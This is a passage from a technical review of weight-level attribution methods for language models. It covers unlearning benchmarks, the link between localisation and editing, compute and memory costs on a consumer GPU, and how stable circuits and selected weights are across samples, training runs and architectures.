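LACUNA extends planting to individual weights. It tests unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model forget particular information. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether unlearning changes the weights where the information is stored or only stops the model from outputting it. They did not introduce a new attribution score.

They created 1,200 synthetic people with invented email addresses, phone numbers and other details, divided them into six groups, and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks. They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Training on ordinary text could change any weight. For text about a synthetic person,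 the program set the gradient to zero outside the weights assigned to that person's group, so only those weights could change.

The share of 5% was a compromise, because neither model memorised enough with 1% or 2% of the weights per group. The planted weights also had to look ordinary, or a method could find them without reference to the memorised information. A classifier trained to recognise them scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing, so they were not obviously different from the other weights.

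Three groups made up the set to forget, which occupied 15% of the eligible weights, and three made up the set to keep. After applying an unlearning method, the researchers scored each weight by how much it had changed and tested whether the planted weights scored higher than the others. They measured this with the ROC AUC, which is 0.5 if the changes are unrelated to the planted weights and 1 if the scores separate them perfectly from the rest. They tried several ways of measuring the change and reported the best result for each method.

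SimNPO is a gradient-based method that can change the whole model. AlphaEdit changes MLP matrices in a range of layers suggested by earlier work with causal tracing. MemFlex uses gradients to choose matrices where the information to forget and the information to keep diverge. OracleGrad uses a simple gradient method, but it has privileged information because it may change only the weights that really hold the information to forget. The table covers the 1-billion-parameter model and email addresses.

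| Method | AUC for the planted weights | Tokens of forgotten addresses still right |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% |

Across both models and all four kinds of personal detail, the first three methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516. OracleGrad could change only the right weights, so its high score does not show that it can find them.

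The larger model's answers don't show whether a method changed the right weights. After MemFlex, the model got only 1.6% of the tokens in the forgotten email addresses right, the same as after OracleGrad. It still gave all the details it was meant to keep, which were of a different kind. The two methods would score the same on a test of the answers alone, even though MemFlex's changes had no relation to the planted weights.

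The difference appeared when the researchers trained the altered models on questions about other synthetic people and then asked again for the forgotten addresses, up to 200 times per person. The models gave many of the addresses after AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. The pattern was less clear for other details, since SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad for phone and driving-licence numbers, and in one case the model leaked nothing after MemFlex.

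Boglioni and colleagues conclude that locating information precisely makes unlearning more robust. However, they do not report a control that applies OracleGrad's objective only to a random 15% of the weights that hold none of the information, so part of OracleGrad's success could come from changing few weights rather than the right ones.

These results are also weaker evidence about attribution than the AUC figures suggest. A method may locate information correctly and then edit a different part of the model. AlphaEdit did not locate anything in these models, because the researchers relied on earlier findings about which layers to edit. They also scattered the planted weights at random, so about 15% of the weights in every eligible layer, head and neuron were planted. A method that gives all the weights in a unit the same score could therefore get an AUC of no more than about 0.5. For the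 same reason, MemFlex's choice of which matrices to change could not be right or wrong. Restricting the measurement to the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could edit did not raise their scores.

The scattering makes LACUNA well suited to weight-level scores such as Wanda and weight×gradient. A researcher could compute either score on questions about the people to forget, use questions about the people to keep as the contrast set, and calculate the AUC against the planted weights. The models and masks are available, but the published experiments cover only unlearning.

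### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Meng and colleagues traced facts to certain MLP layers and then changed facts by editing weights there. The edits' success seems to confirm the location, but Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun argued in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), according to Chang and colleagues, that an edit's success is uncorrelated with localisation. Lee, Hwang, Lim and Kim (2025) asked the same question about unlearning. According to Boglioni and colleagues, both works found that success did not causally depend on targeting the located parameters.

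The three-weight example shows how this can happen. The network multiplies $h_3$ by zero before adding it to the output. Call that multiplier $u$, so that

$$m = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 1.5) + u\,h_3$$

With $h_3 = 3$, changing $u$ from 0 to −0.5 lowers the metric from 1.5 to 0. This abolishes the behaviour, although $u$ contributed nothing to it before the edit and removing $u$ would have had no effect. The edit adds a signal that cancels the original one and leaves the weights that produce the behaviour unchanged.

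Chang and colleagues designed DEL with this problem in mind. Setting neurons to zero leaves a researcher much less freedom than training new values, so erasing a passage this way is better evidence that the neurons helped to produce it. The evidence is still not conclusive, because removing a neuron can disturb later layers that never used it for the passage.

In LACUNA, the unlearning methods could suppress the planted details without targeting the right weights, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' argument. But the suppressed information often came back after a little more training, and for email addresses it came back least when the edits had been confined to the weights that held it. The location of an edit may therefore matter more when the change has to survive further training, though it may hardly matter for changing only a model's current output.

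The example also shows how two gradient scores differ. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $h_3 = 3$, so ranking by gradient size puts $u$ high. Its weight×gradient score is zero because $u$ is zero. The plain gradient identifies weights that could change the behaviour, including ones that play no part in it now.

### A gradient mask against a matched random one

The same distinction matters for a recent study in which gradient attribution did worse than chance. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, trained a model on five tasks in sequence and asked which weights to train to minimise forgetting. They are a different group from the one that proposed Wanda.

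They used LoRA, a method that leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant. $B$ starts at zero, so that training begins from the original model. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \alpha B^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

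which is also zero at the start. A gradient ranking made before training can therefore select only weights in $B$, whereas an ordinary random control selects from both matrices. Comparing the two changes the method of selection and the pool of candidates at once. When the researchers made this unfair comparison on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, they found no reliable difference in forgetting (an average rise in loss of 0.437 with the gradient mask and 0.428 with the random one).

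In the fair comparison, both masks contained the same number of weights: 1,651,508, or 10% of those in $B$. The gradient mask contained the weights with the largest average absolute gradient on 64 general instructions. The model was then trained on programming, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing, in that order, with only the selected weights updated. Forgetting was measured on the first four tasks, as the average rise in loss from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence.

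The random mask did better than the gradient mask in all seven runs, averaging 0.294 compared with 0.449 (lower is better). About 80% of the difference came from the medical task, and there was no reliable difference on the legal task. On a second model, Phi-2, the random mask did better in all four runs, by an average of 0.115.

In every run and on every task, the model had a lower loss immediately after training on that task with the gradient mask than with the random mask, but it later forgot more. Forgetting is the rise in loss from that starting point, so a mask that allows less learning could look better because the model has less to forget. This does not fully explain the random mask's advantage, because the final loss on the earlier tasks was also lower with the random mask in six of the seven runs, by 0.081 on average.

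The results were less clear for accuracy, which the researchers could measure reliably only on the two multiple-choice tasks. On those tasks, the gradient mask retained an average of 0.94 percentage points more accuracy than the random mask. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 points in favour of the random mask to 4.8 points in favour of the gradient mask, so these runs don't establish which mask preserves accuracy better.

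The gradient mask also spread its weights less evenly over the model than the random mask. It selected 29% of the candidates in the $B$ matrices attached to the attention output and only 4% in those attached to the MLP output, while the random mask selected 10% everywhere. To test whether this caused the extra forgetting, the researchers distributed the gradient mask's budget evenly over the matrices. In three of four runs, the result stayed close to that of the original gradient mask, so the uneven spread does not seem to be the main cause, though the researchers do not consider four runs conclusive.

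The study gives good reason to match controls carefully, but it provides little evidence about which weights produce an existing behaviour. All the candidates in $B$ were zero when the researchers scored them. Like $u$ in the example above, they contributed nothing to the model, so their removal effects and weight×gradient scores were all zero. The gradient could only show which of them would change the loss fastest once training began.

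Even as advice about training, the result applies only to a mask chosen before the first task and then kept fixed, and mainly to one order of tasks. In a single run with the order reversed, forgetting fell to about a quarter of its usual level with every mask, a much larger change than the difference between masks. A researcher who cares only about learning one new task might still prefer the gradient mask. When Li and Bhaskara trained Llama models on mathematics, their estimated gradient scores likewise beat random selection.

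The result also does not carry over to forward-only scores. Sun and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between the Wanda score and the size of the gradient across two million sampled weights of Qwen2.5-3B, so one score's performance in a test is almost no guide to the other's.

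## Memory and time on a single consumer GPU

Christ and colleagues considered gradients too computationally demanding for large models. Gradients take both time and memory to compute, but memory is the main obstacle, as the example below shows.

### Time

This example uses a model shaped like Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers, $d = 4{,}096$, 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 MLP neurons. The data are 100 prompts of 50 tokens each, or 5,000 tokens. We assume that in practice the GPU performs 20 trillion additions and multiplications per second (20 TFLOP/s).

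In a forward pass, the GPU does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. One pass over the data therefore takes

$$\frac{2 \times (8\times10^9) \times 5{,}000}{20\times10^{12}} = 4\ \text{seconds}$$

The backward pass requires two matrix products for each one in the forward pass. One computes the metric's sensitivity to a layer's inputs, which is used to compute gradients in the layer below, and the other computes the layer's weight gradients. Together they take 4 operations per weight per token, so the backward pass takes 8 seconds and the two passes together take 12 seconds.

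The estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic inside the attention heads, which adds well under 1% for prompts this short. It also leaves out any time the GPU spends waiting for data. Real runs will be slower, but the large differences between methods should remain.

Single removal needs a new forward pass over the data for every part. At 4 seconds per pass, the heads take 68 minutes and the neurons 21 days. Storing the residual stream at the start of each layer roughly halves these times, because removing a part changes nothing in the layers before it. Using 10 prompts instead of 100 cuts the neuron run to about two days, but makes the scores noisier. Measuring a separate effect for each neuron at each of the 50 tokens would take nearly three years.

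### Memory

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so the model's weights take 16 GB. A full set of weight gradients at the same precision takes another 16 GB. The total of 32 GB already exceeds the memory of a 24 GB consumer card.

Backpropagation also needs activations from the forward pass. The inputs to the weight matrices alone come to 26,624 numbers per token in each layer, or 1.7 MB per token over all 32 layers. That is 85 MB for one prompt and 8.5 GB for all 100 at once. Software usually stores several times as much, because it also keeps the values on both sides of each nonlinearity. If the researcher processes short prompts one at a time, the activations take up much less memory than the gradients.

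The Wanda score needs almost no extra memory. The program keeps a running total of each input's squares as it processes the prompts, and discards the activations. The query, key and value matrices share one set of inputs, as do the two input matrices of a gated MLP, so the whole model needs 851,968 totals, which take 3.4 MB at four bytes each. The program can then compute the scores one matrix at a time.

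A gradient cannot be compressed this way, because one number per input and one per output are generally not enough to reconstruct its sum over tokens.

Forward-only scores mainly save memory, since the difference between 4 and 12 seconds hardly matters. Exhaustive patching can run on any machine that can run the model, but takes much longer than computing gradients.

### Reducing the memory that gradients need

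Attribution doesn't need the 16 GB for gradients, because the program doesn't have to hold them all at once. As soon as the backward pass has produced the gradients for one layer, the program can multiply them by the weights, record the highest scores and delete the gradients. One layer of this model has about 218 million weights, so its gradients take 0.44 GB.

Checkpointing reduces the memory needed for activations. The program stores only the residual stream at the start of each layer, which takes 1.3 GB for all 5,000 tokens, and recomputes each layer's other activations when the backward pass reaches it. This adds roughly one forward pass, raising the total time from 12 to 16 seconds.

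Together, the two techniques bring the total to roughly 19 GB: 16 GB of weights, 1.3 GB of checkpoints, 0.44 GB of gradients and about 1 GB of working memory for one layer. This assumes the metric is computed only at the last token of each prompt, because logits for every token would take more memory. The total fits on a 24 GB card, but the method needs more careful programming than an ordinary backward pass.

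A simpler option is to run the data through once for each layer, with weight gradients switched off for all the others. Each of the 32 runs backpropagates only as far as the chosen layer. Together they take a little over three minutes, still far less than the 68 minutes for removing the heads.

Many scores don't need weight gradients. Attribution patching and weight×gradient scores for whole neurons use only the gradients of activations. Skipping the weight gradients halves the backward pass to 4 seconds and frees the 16 GB they would take up. The lower memory use agrees with the small difference in peak memory that Jantsch and colleagues measured between their backward method and activation patching on short prompts.

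Attribution patching then takes 12 seconds for 100 pairs of prompts, with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. The version by Kramár and colleagues that blocks one layer at a time needs 32 more backward passes per pair here, which add about two minutes. Testing the 1,000 highest-ranked activations by actually patching them takes another 67 minutes, which is nearly all of the total time.

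On a card with less than 16 GB, the program can use offloading, which keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and copies each layer to the GPU when needed. If the connection carries 16 GB per second, copying the whole model takes a second. A forward and a backward pass each need one copy, so offloading adds about 2 seconds if all the prompts run together, but over three minutes if they run one at a time. Offloading helps forward-only scores just as much. Storing the weights in fewer bits (quantisation) also saves memory, but it complicates backward passes.

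### A measured profile of gradient attribution

Sun and colleagues, who compared a gradient mask with a random one in their LoRA study, also measured the resources attribution needs. They scored all 3.09 billion 16-bit weights of Qwen2.5-3B.

| Score | Peak GPU memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 13.8 GB | 584.9 s |
| Version of Wanda | 7.4 GB | 12.1 s |

The memory figures agree well with the arithmetic above. The difference is 6.4 GB, and a full set of 16-bit gradients for this model takes about 6.2 GB.

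The gradient-based method took 48 times as long as the gradient-free one, although the arithmetic predicts a ratio of about three if both process the same text. Sun and colleagues do not explain the gap or name the GPU, and the figures come from a single profiling run. The extra time may come from how the program stored and combined the gradients. The measurement is weak evidence that computing gradients has to be this slow, but a researcher who runs unoptimised code may well see similar delays.

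No method in the study used this full-model setup. To compute the gradient mask, Sun and colleagues scored only the LoRA weights, stored the base model in 4 bits, and used checkpointing. That pass needed about 0.73 GB beyond the base model. An earlier run without checkpointing needed about 3.7 GB, but it allowed texts up to twice as long, so checkpointing probably explains only part of the difference.

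They also point out that fine-tuning needs a backward pass anyway. If the model will be fine-tuned on the same machine, avoiding gradients during attribution would not lower the project's peak memory. It would save the time for the attribution pass, which processed 64 examples, while training used 500 per task.

### Activation statistics on ordinary computers

Forward-only statistics are already in everyday use. The open-source program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, includes a tool that runs a text file through a model and adds up the squared activations to produce an "importance matrix". A GPU makes this faster but is optional. The quantisation program can use the matrix to preserve more of the model's quality when it stores the weights in fewer bits.

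The square root of each sum is the norm $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ in the Wanda score, so the tool computes everything Wanda needs except the weights. A researcher could run it once on arithmetic problems and once on ordinary text, then subtract one list of top weights from the other. The result would be close to MathNeuro's but not identical, because MathNeuro takes a norm for each example before adding, whereas the tool adds the squares over the whole text. This gives examples with large activations more influence in the tool's scores.

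Importance matrix files are small. *Ornith 1.0 9B imatrix only*, published by the user aney, contains 1.28 million numbers for a 9-billion-parameter model, or about 5 MB at four bytes each. A forward pass over the 4 million tokens of text used to make it takes about an hour at 20 TFLOP/s, so the amount of text can affect the running time more than the choice between a forward-only score and a gradient does.

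### Bonsai

Removal tests can also cover more parts in less time if each run removes many of them. Kolawole, Dery and colleagues (2024), in *Everybody Prune Now*, use this in Bonsai, a method for pruning attention heads and MLP neurons with forward passes alone. Each round has four steps:

1. Score every remaining head and neuron with a forward-only measure, such as a version of Wanda for whole components.
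2. Protect the highest-scoring components, then create random sub-models by removing some of the others. Components with low scores are more likely to go.
3. Run each sub-model on sample texts, record how well it predicts them, and fit one score per component by linear regression, with a penalty on large scores.
4. Remove the components with the lowest fitted scores, and start the next round with the smaller model.

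Bonsai's regression resembles COAR's, but Bonsai used at most 1,000 sub-models for about 70,000 components, while COAR used at least 50,000 random ablations per example. In the worked example, 1,000 sub-models at 4 seconds each would take 67 minutes, about as long as removing each head once.

A thousand measurements cannot determine 70,000 separate scores, so many of the scores depend heavily on the starting measure and the penalty. When Kolawole and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-2 7B, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.1 to 61.6 with 200 sub-models and to 22.1 with 1,000. With 50 sub-models, the result was not a valid number. Attribution needs accurate individual scores, whereas pruning can tolerate errors in them as long as removing the chosen half together does limited damage.

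Pruning half of the model by the forward-only measure alone gave a perplexity of 405.7. Testing sub-models without the regression reduced this to 146.6, and adding the regression reduced it to 61.6. The forward-only measure was therefore a poor guide to which parts the model could lose at this level of pruning, and even a few hundred removal tests improved on it greatly.

Bonsai's results also depend heavily on the behaviour metric. Kolawole and colleagues pruned 35% of the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, using how well it predicted general text as the metric, and then fine-tuned it on general text. The model's average score on five multiple-choice tests fell from 62.6% to 52.7%, but its score on the GSM8K word problems fell from 54.8% to 6.4%. They attribute the larger drop to the metric, which can give a low value to components that matter for specialised reasoning. A researcher looking for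 those components would use the loss on word problems instead.

Bonsai can run on LLaMA-2 7B in about 20 GB of memory, with 14 GB for the weights and the rest for a forward pass over one text of 4,096 tokens. Kolawole and colleagues compare this with 80 to 640 GB for four gradient-based pruning methods. Those figures match the total memory of the GPUs that other researchers used to run the methods, so actual peak use may have been lower. Sheared LLaMA, the method listed at 640 GB, also continues to train the model while pruning it.

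The experiments ran on a 48 GB professional card, which allowed batches of four to eight texts. Bonsai took up to four hours with the best settings and about 15 minutes with fewer tests. It would be slower on a 24 GB card because the batches would be smaller.

### Patching in mixed precision

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up ACDC, a method that tests the connections between components one at a time. It makes each patching run faster instead of reducing the number of runs.

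Using 8-bit numbers throughout would save time and memory, but it would ruin the measurement, because patching depends on small differences that 8-bit formats round away. In the format that Wang and colleagues used, consecutive numbers between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, so if a patched connection adds 0.5 to 16, the result rounds back to 16 and the effect is lost.

PAHQ therefore uses 32 bits only for the attention head at the start of the tested connection. It uses 8 bits for the other heads and 16 for the rest of the model. The 32-bit weights stay in the computer's main memory until needed, and the program copies them to the GPU while the GPU processes the 8-bit heads.

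The table shows results for GPT-2 small on the two-name task. The ROC AUC here is for connections in the hand-made circuit instead of heads.

| Version of ACDC | Time | Memory | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 99 min | 6.23 GB | 0.98 |
| Everything in 8 bits | 28 min | 4.15 GB | 0.53 |
| PAHQ | 21 min | 4.24 GB | 0.96 |

PAHQ took a fifth of the time with little loss of accuracy. When copying and computing did not overlap, it took 94 minutes, so handling memory transfers poorly can cancel nearly all the time saved by lower precision. Reducing the other heads to 4 bits lowered the ROC AUC to 0.61.

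Wang and colleagues also compared PAHQ with Edge Pruning, a gradient-based method that learns a mask over the connections. PAHQ took 22 minutes and used 5 GB of memory, while Edge Pruning took about three and a half hours and used 33 GB. But the predictions of Edge Pruning's circuits were much closer to the full model's. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 0.19 to 0.27, compared with 0.83 for PAHQ.

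Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a 96 GB server GPU, but PAHQ used little enough memory on GPT-2 small to fit on most consumer cards. Their largest model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that PAHQ does not solve the problem of exhaustive patching on very large models. The model in the worked example has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers. Testing one connection per pair would take more than 23 days, and a fivefold speed-up would still take almost five days.

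They also expect gradient-based methods such as EAP to benefit less. These methods score many connections in one backward pass, so all the components involved would have to stay in high precision at once, which would remove much of the saving.

### Costs side by side

The table applies each method to the worked example. Extra memory is what a method needs beyond the 16 GB of weights and the memory for an ordinary forward pass. The MathNeuro row assumes a contrast set as large as the behaviour set, and the rows for attribution patching and integrated gradients assume one prompt at a time and no weight gradients.

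| Method | Passes over the data | Time | Extra memory | Finest unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 1 forward | 4 s | 3.4 MB | Weight |
| MathNeuro | 1 forward on each of 2 sets | 8 s | 6.8 MB | Weight |
| Weight×gradient, all gradients held at once | 1 forward, 1 backward | 12 s | 16 GB or more | Weight |
| Weight×gradient, one layer at a time with checkpointing | 2 forward, 1 backward | 16 s | About 3 GB | Weight |
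| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 12 s | Under 1 GB | Neuron at one token |
| Integrated gradients on activations, 10 steps | 10 forward, 10 backward | 80 s | Under 1 GB | Neuron at one token |
| Single removal of every head | 1,024 forward | 68 min | Almost none | Head |
| Single removal of every neuron | 458,752 forward | 21 days | Almost none | Neuron |
| Bonsai's regression, 1,000 sub-models | 1,000 forward | 67 min | Almost none | Neuron, imprecisely |
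| COAR, 100,000 random ablations | 100,000 forward | 4.6 days | Almost none | Row of a matrix or a small group of rows |
| SPSA for every weight | About 16 billion forward | 2,000 years | Almost none | Weight |

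## Stability across samples, training runs and architectures

The computing requirements above are for scoring one trained network on one calibration set. Repeating the scoring with new examples may select different weights. Retraining the network from a different random starting point may put the behaviour in different components. A method that works on one architecture may work badly, or not at all, on another. A method can be reliable under any one of these changes without being reliable under the other two.

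### Measuring overlap

When two runs select the same number of weights, their overlap is the share of the weights selected in one run that are also selected in the other. Two random selections that each contain a share $p$ of all weights overlap by $p$ on average, so an overlap of 20% is poor when each run selects the top 15% of weights but good when each selects the top 1%.

Many papers instead use the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of equal length share a fraction $o$ of their items, their Jaccard index is $o/(2-o)$. An overlap of 95% gives 0.90, and an overlap of 50% gives only 0.33.

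### MathNeuro on new samples

In Llama 3.2 1B, Christ and colleagues found that the weights identified from different random samples of 100 or more examples overlapped by roughly 95%, whatever percentage of top weights they started from. Random lists of weights about the same size as the ones they pruned would overlap by about 2%.

The two runs agree partly because each weight's absolute value is the same in both, and only the input sizes can change. A matrix with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has 4.2 million weights but only 2,048 input sizes for each data set. The overlap therefore mostly shows that a few thousand averages are reproducible, as expected when each one covers thousands of tokens.

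The fixed weights can keep the rankings from two runs similar. Suppose the weights in a matrix follow a normal distribution and the inputs are all about the same size. If each input were randomly made 10% larger or smaller in the second run, the two lists of the top 5% of weights would still overlap by nearly 80%.

Different tasks also share many of their top weights. Christ and colleagues took the top 15% of weights for mathematics and removed those that were also top weights for the contrast set, which left less than 2% of the model. Roughly 85 to 90% of the top mathematics weights were therefore shared, compared with 15% expected by chance. The 95% figure is more impressive because it applies to the weights left after subtraction, where small changes in input size matter more. It is good evidence that the difference between the two data sets is reproducible.

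Reproducible scores can still be wrong. Ranking weights by magnitude gives 100% overlap between any two samples because it uses no data. In the three-weight example, Wanda ranks the irrelevant weight $c$ first on every sample with similar inputs.

### Gradient-based circuits on new samples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of EAP-IG, a variant of EAP that uses integrated gradients to score connections between components. They drew 100 new data sets from the original by bootstrap resampling, which picks examples at random with replacement. They also tried newly generated data sets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

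| Task and model | Bootstrap | New data sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Two names, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two names, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not run |
| Verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not run |
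| Verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not run |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 under bootstrap resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations reached this threshold.

The low bootstrap figures may partly reflect poor circuits. On the two-name task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama 3.2 1B disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of examples, compared with 15% for the circuits from new data sets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a large difference, so something else about the runs may have differed. Some circuits were also tiny. With the default settings, the two-name circuit for the Instruct model had seven connections, and two circuits of that size that share five connections have a Jaccard index of only 0.56.

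To find the source of the instability, Méloux and colleagues also patched every connection in GPT-2 small and recorded the exact effect on each example. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP, the version that measures the gradient at one point, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. So the true effects vary between examples, and the gradient approximation adds noise.

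Averaging reduces both kinds of variation. With 100 examples, the standard error of the average is about 5% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if it equals the mean. Connections with large effects should easily stay in the circuit, while those near the cut-off will move in and out of it.

The method's settings matter too. Méloux and colleagues varied the settings and the resampling together on the year task in GPT-2 small and obtained 330 circuits. Of the 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

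Other studies report higher stability. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports IoUs between 0.8 and 1.0 for circuits found with three random seeds and different subsets of the data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average IoU of 0.973 for image classes, using a procedure that combines 1,000 random deletions. That figure comes from repeating the procedure with different seeds, which is a weaker test than drawing new examples.

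Circuits can also differ with little effect on their use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built two circuits of learned features in Gemma 2 2B, one from each of two samples of examples. For sycophancy, the Jaccard index between the circuits' connections was only 0.58. To change the model's behaviour, the method averages the features in a circuit into one direction per layer. But the directions from the two circuits had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and their effects on behaviour were nearly the same.

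None of this shows that forward-only scores are more stable than gradients, because MathNeuro's 95% is for weights and the figures above are for connections. Weight×gradient also contains the fixed factor $|W|$, but multiplies it by a gradient that varies across weights and can change sign between examples. Computing both scores on the same samples would settle the question.

### Smaller units are less stable

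Li and Subramani measured how much the components selected for different examples overlap. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG to list the top 10% of components. They then calculated what share of each list consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the lists. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% for individual MLP neurons. Even 3.9% is above chance, because practically no neuron would appear in half of the lists if they were random.

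Removing the recurring neurons hurt most tasks more than removing random neurons did, and the damage was more task-specific than the damage from removing whole components. The components recurred partly because the same MLP blocks scored highly on every task. As with weight magnitude, a score can be stable because the parts it ranks highly matter for every task.

Changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and by RelP had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits found by EAP-IG for two different tasks.

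*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found the same contrast in ESM-3, a model trained on proteins. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in at least one of five runs, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons.

Rankings from single examples can be even less stable. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used gradients to rank the neurons in one layer separately for each of several recordings of a model stuck in a loop. In the smaller of two models, the rankings for recordings from the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.06 and shared about 10 of their top 100 neurons. The study therefore used the ranking only to suggest candidates and chose among them using interventions.

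### Retraining the network

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. Neurons and single weights can't be matched across networks by position, because swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, and training favours neither order. Two networks could therefore compute the same function while their lists of top weights overlapped only by chance.

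To match neurons across two networks, researchers run both on the same texts and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calls a neuron universal if it activates for the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), only 1 to 5% of neurons in GPT-2 models meet this standard. The review adds that polysemantic neurons may hide some of the similarity, because two models can contain the same features but divide them among neurons differently.

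*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) trained five models from scratch and found that ablating the few universal neurons significantly increased the loss, so these neurons do seem to matter. Over 80% of the neurons that became universal were still universal at later stages of training.

Attention heads show more regularity, though in their function rather than their position. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token. They tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps in every run, but their positions varied between seeds and even more between models. *Position* (2026) cites a similar result for heads that help identify the intended sense of a word.

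A list of weights describes one trained network. It can carry over to a fine-tuned copy, which starts from the same weights in the same positions, but not to a network trained separately. A method's accuracy can also change with retraining, as it did for gradients in Ye's sorting models.

### The rescaling test

Two networks can have different weights but compute exactly the same function. A good attribution method should give them equivalent scores, and checking this requires no data.

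Take a ReLU neuron, multiply its incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\alpha$, and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the neuron's activation is $\alpha$ times as large, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the change exactly. The scores change as follows:

| Score | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
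| Magnitude | Multiplied by $\alpha$ | Divided by $\alpha$ |
| Wanda | Multiplied by $\alpha$ | Same |
| Plain gradient | Divided by $\alpha$ | Multiplied by $\alpha$ |
| Weight×gradient | Same | Same |
| Removal effect | Same | Same |

Rescaling a neuron leaves the Wanda scores of its outgoing weights unchanged, because the larger activation makes up for the smaller weight. The scores of its incoming weights do change, because the weights are rescaled but their inputs are not. In the three-weight example, setting $\alpha = 10$ on the first neuron raises both $a$ and its Wanda score from 2 to 20. This ranks $a$ far above $b$, although the network's behaviour has not changed.

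Ranking within a row avoids the problem because all of a neuron's incoming weights are in the same row of $W_1$, so rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor and keeps their order. Sun and colleagues' pruning rule therefore passes the test, but MathNeuro, which ranks weights across a whole layer, does not. Subtraction makes the effect less predictable. In the earlier example where MathNeuro kept weights between 1 and 2, it would keep a weight of 1.5 but discard it if rescaling doubled or halved it.

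Real networks may not contain extreme cases, because training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and for a given function this penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. A method can also pass the test and still be inaccurate. Single removal, for example, passes but gives $a$ and $b$ a score of zero.

Attention heads allow a stricter test. A head's output depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through their product, so replacing $W_V$ with $W_V M$ and $W_O$ with $M^{-1}W_O$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$. If $M$ is a 45-degree rotation, two value weights of 1 and 0 on the same input both become 0.71, and each carries half the signal that the first weight carried alone. Every single-weight score in this report fails this test, including the removal effect, but the removal effect of the whole head stays the same. The credit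 given to a single weight in these two matrices therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### What other architectures require

In gated MLPs, the rescaling test still works on the linear part of each neuron, whatever function the gate uses. Removal needs no change, since zeroing a neuron's outgoing weights still silences it. Wanda scores both sets of incoming weights using the same input sizes, and these scores don't depend on whether the gate was open. LAPE counts how often an activation is above zero, so the researcher has to choose between counting the gate and counting the product of the gate and the linear part, which can be negative while the gate is positive. MathNeuro's pruning results were similar on Phi 1.5, which has ungated MLPs, and on the Llama and Gemma models, which have gated ones. LAPE's pruning results on these models were erratic.

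Llama 3 8B uses grouped-query attention, so each key or value matrix serves four heads. To remove just one head, a researcher has to zero that head's output or its part of $W_O$. Wanda's score for a shared weight doesn't depend on how many heads use it. Backpropagation adds the gradients from the four heads, so a weight that raises the metric through one head and lowers it equally through another gets a score of zero.

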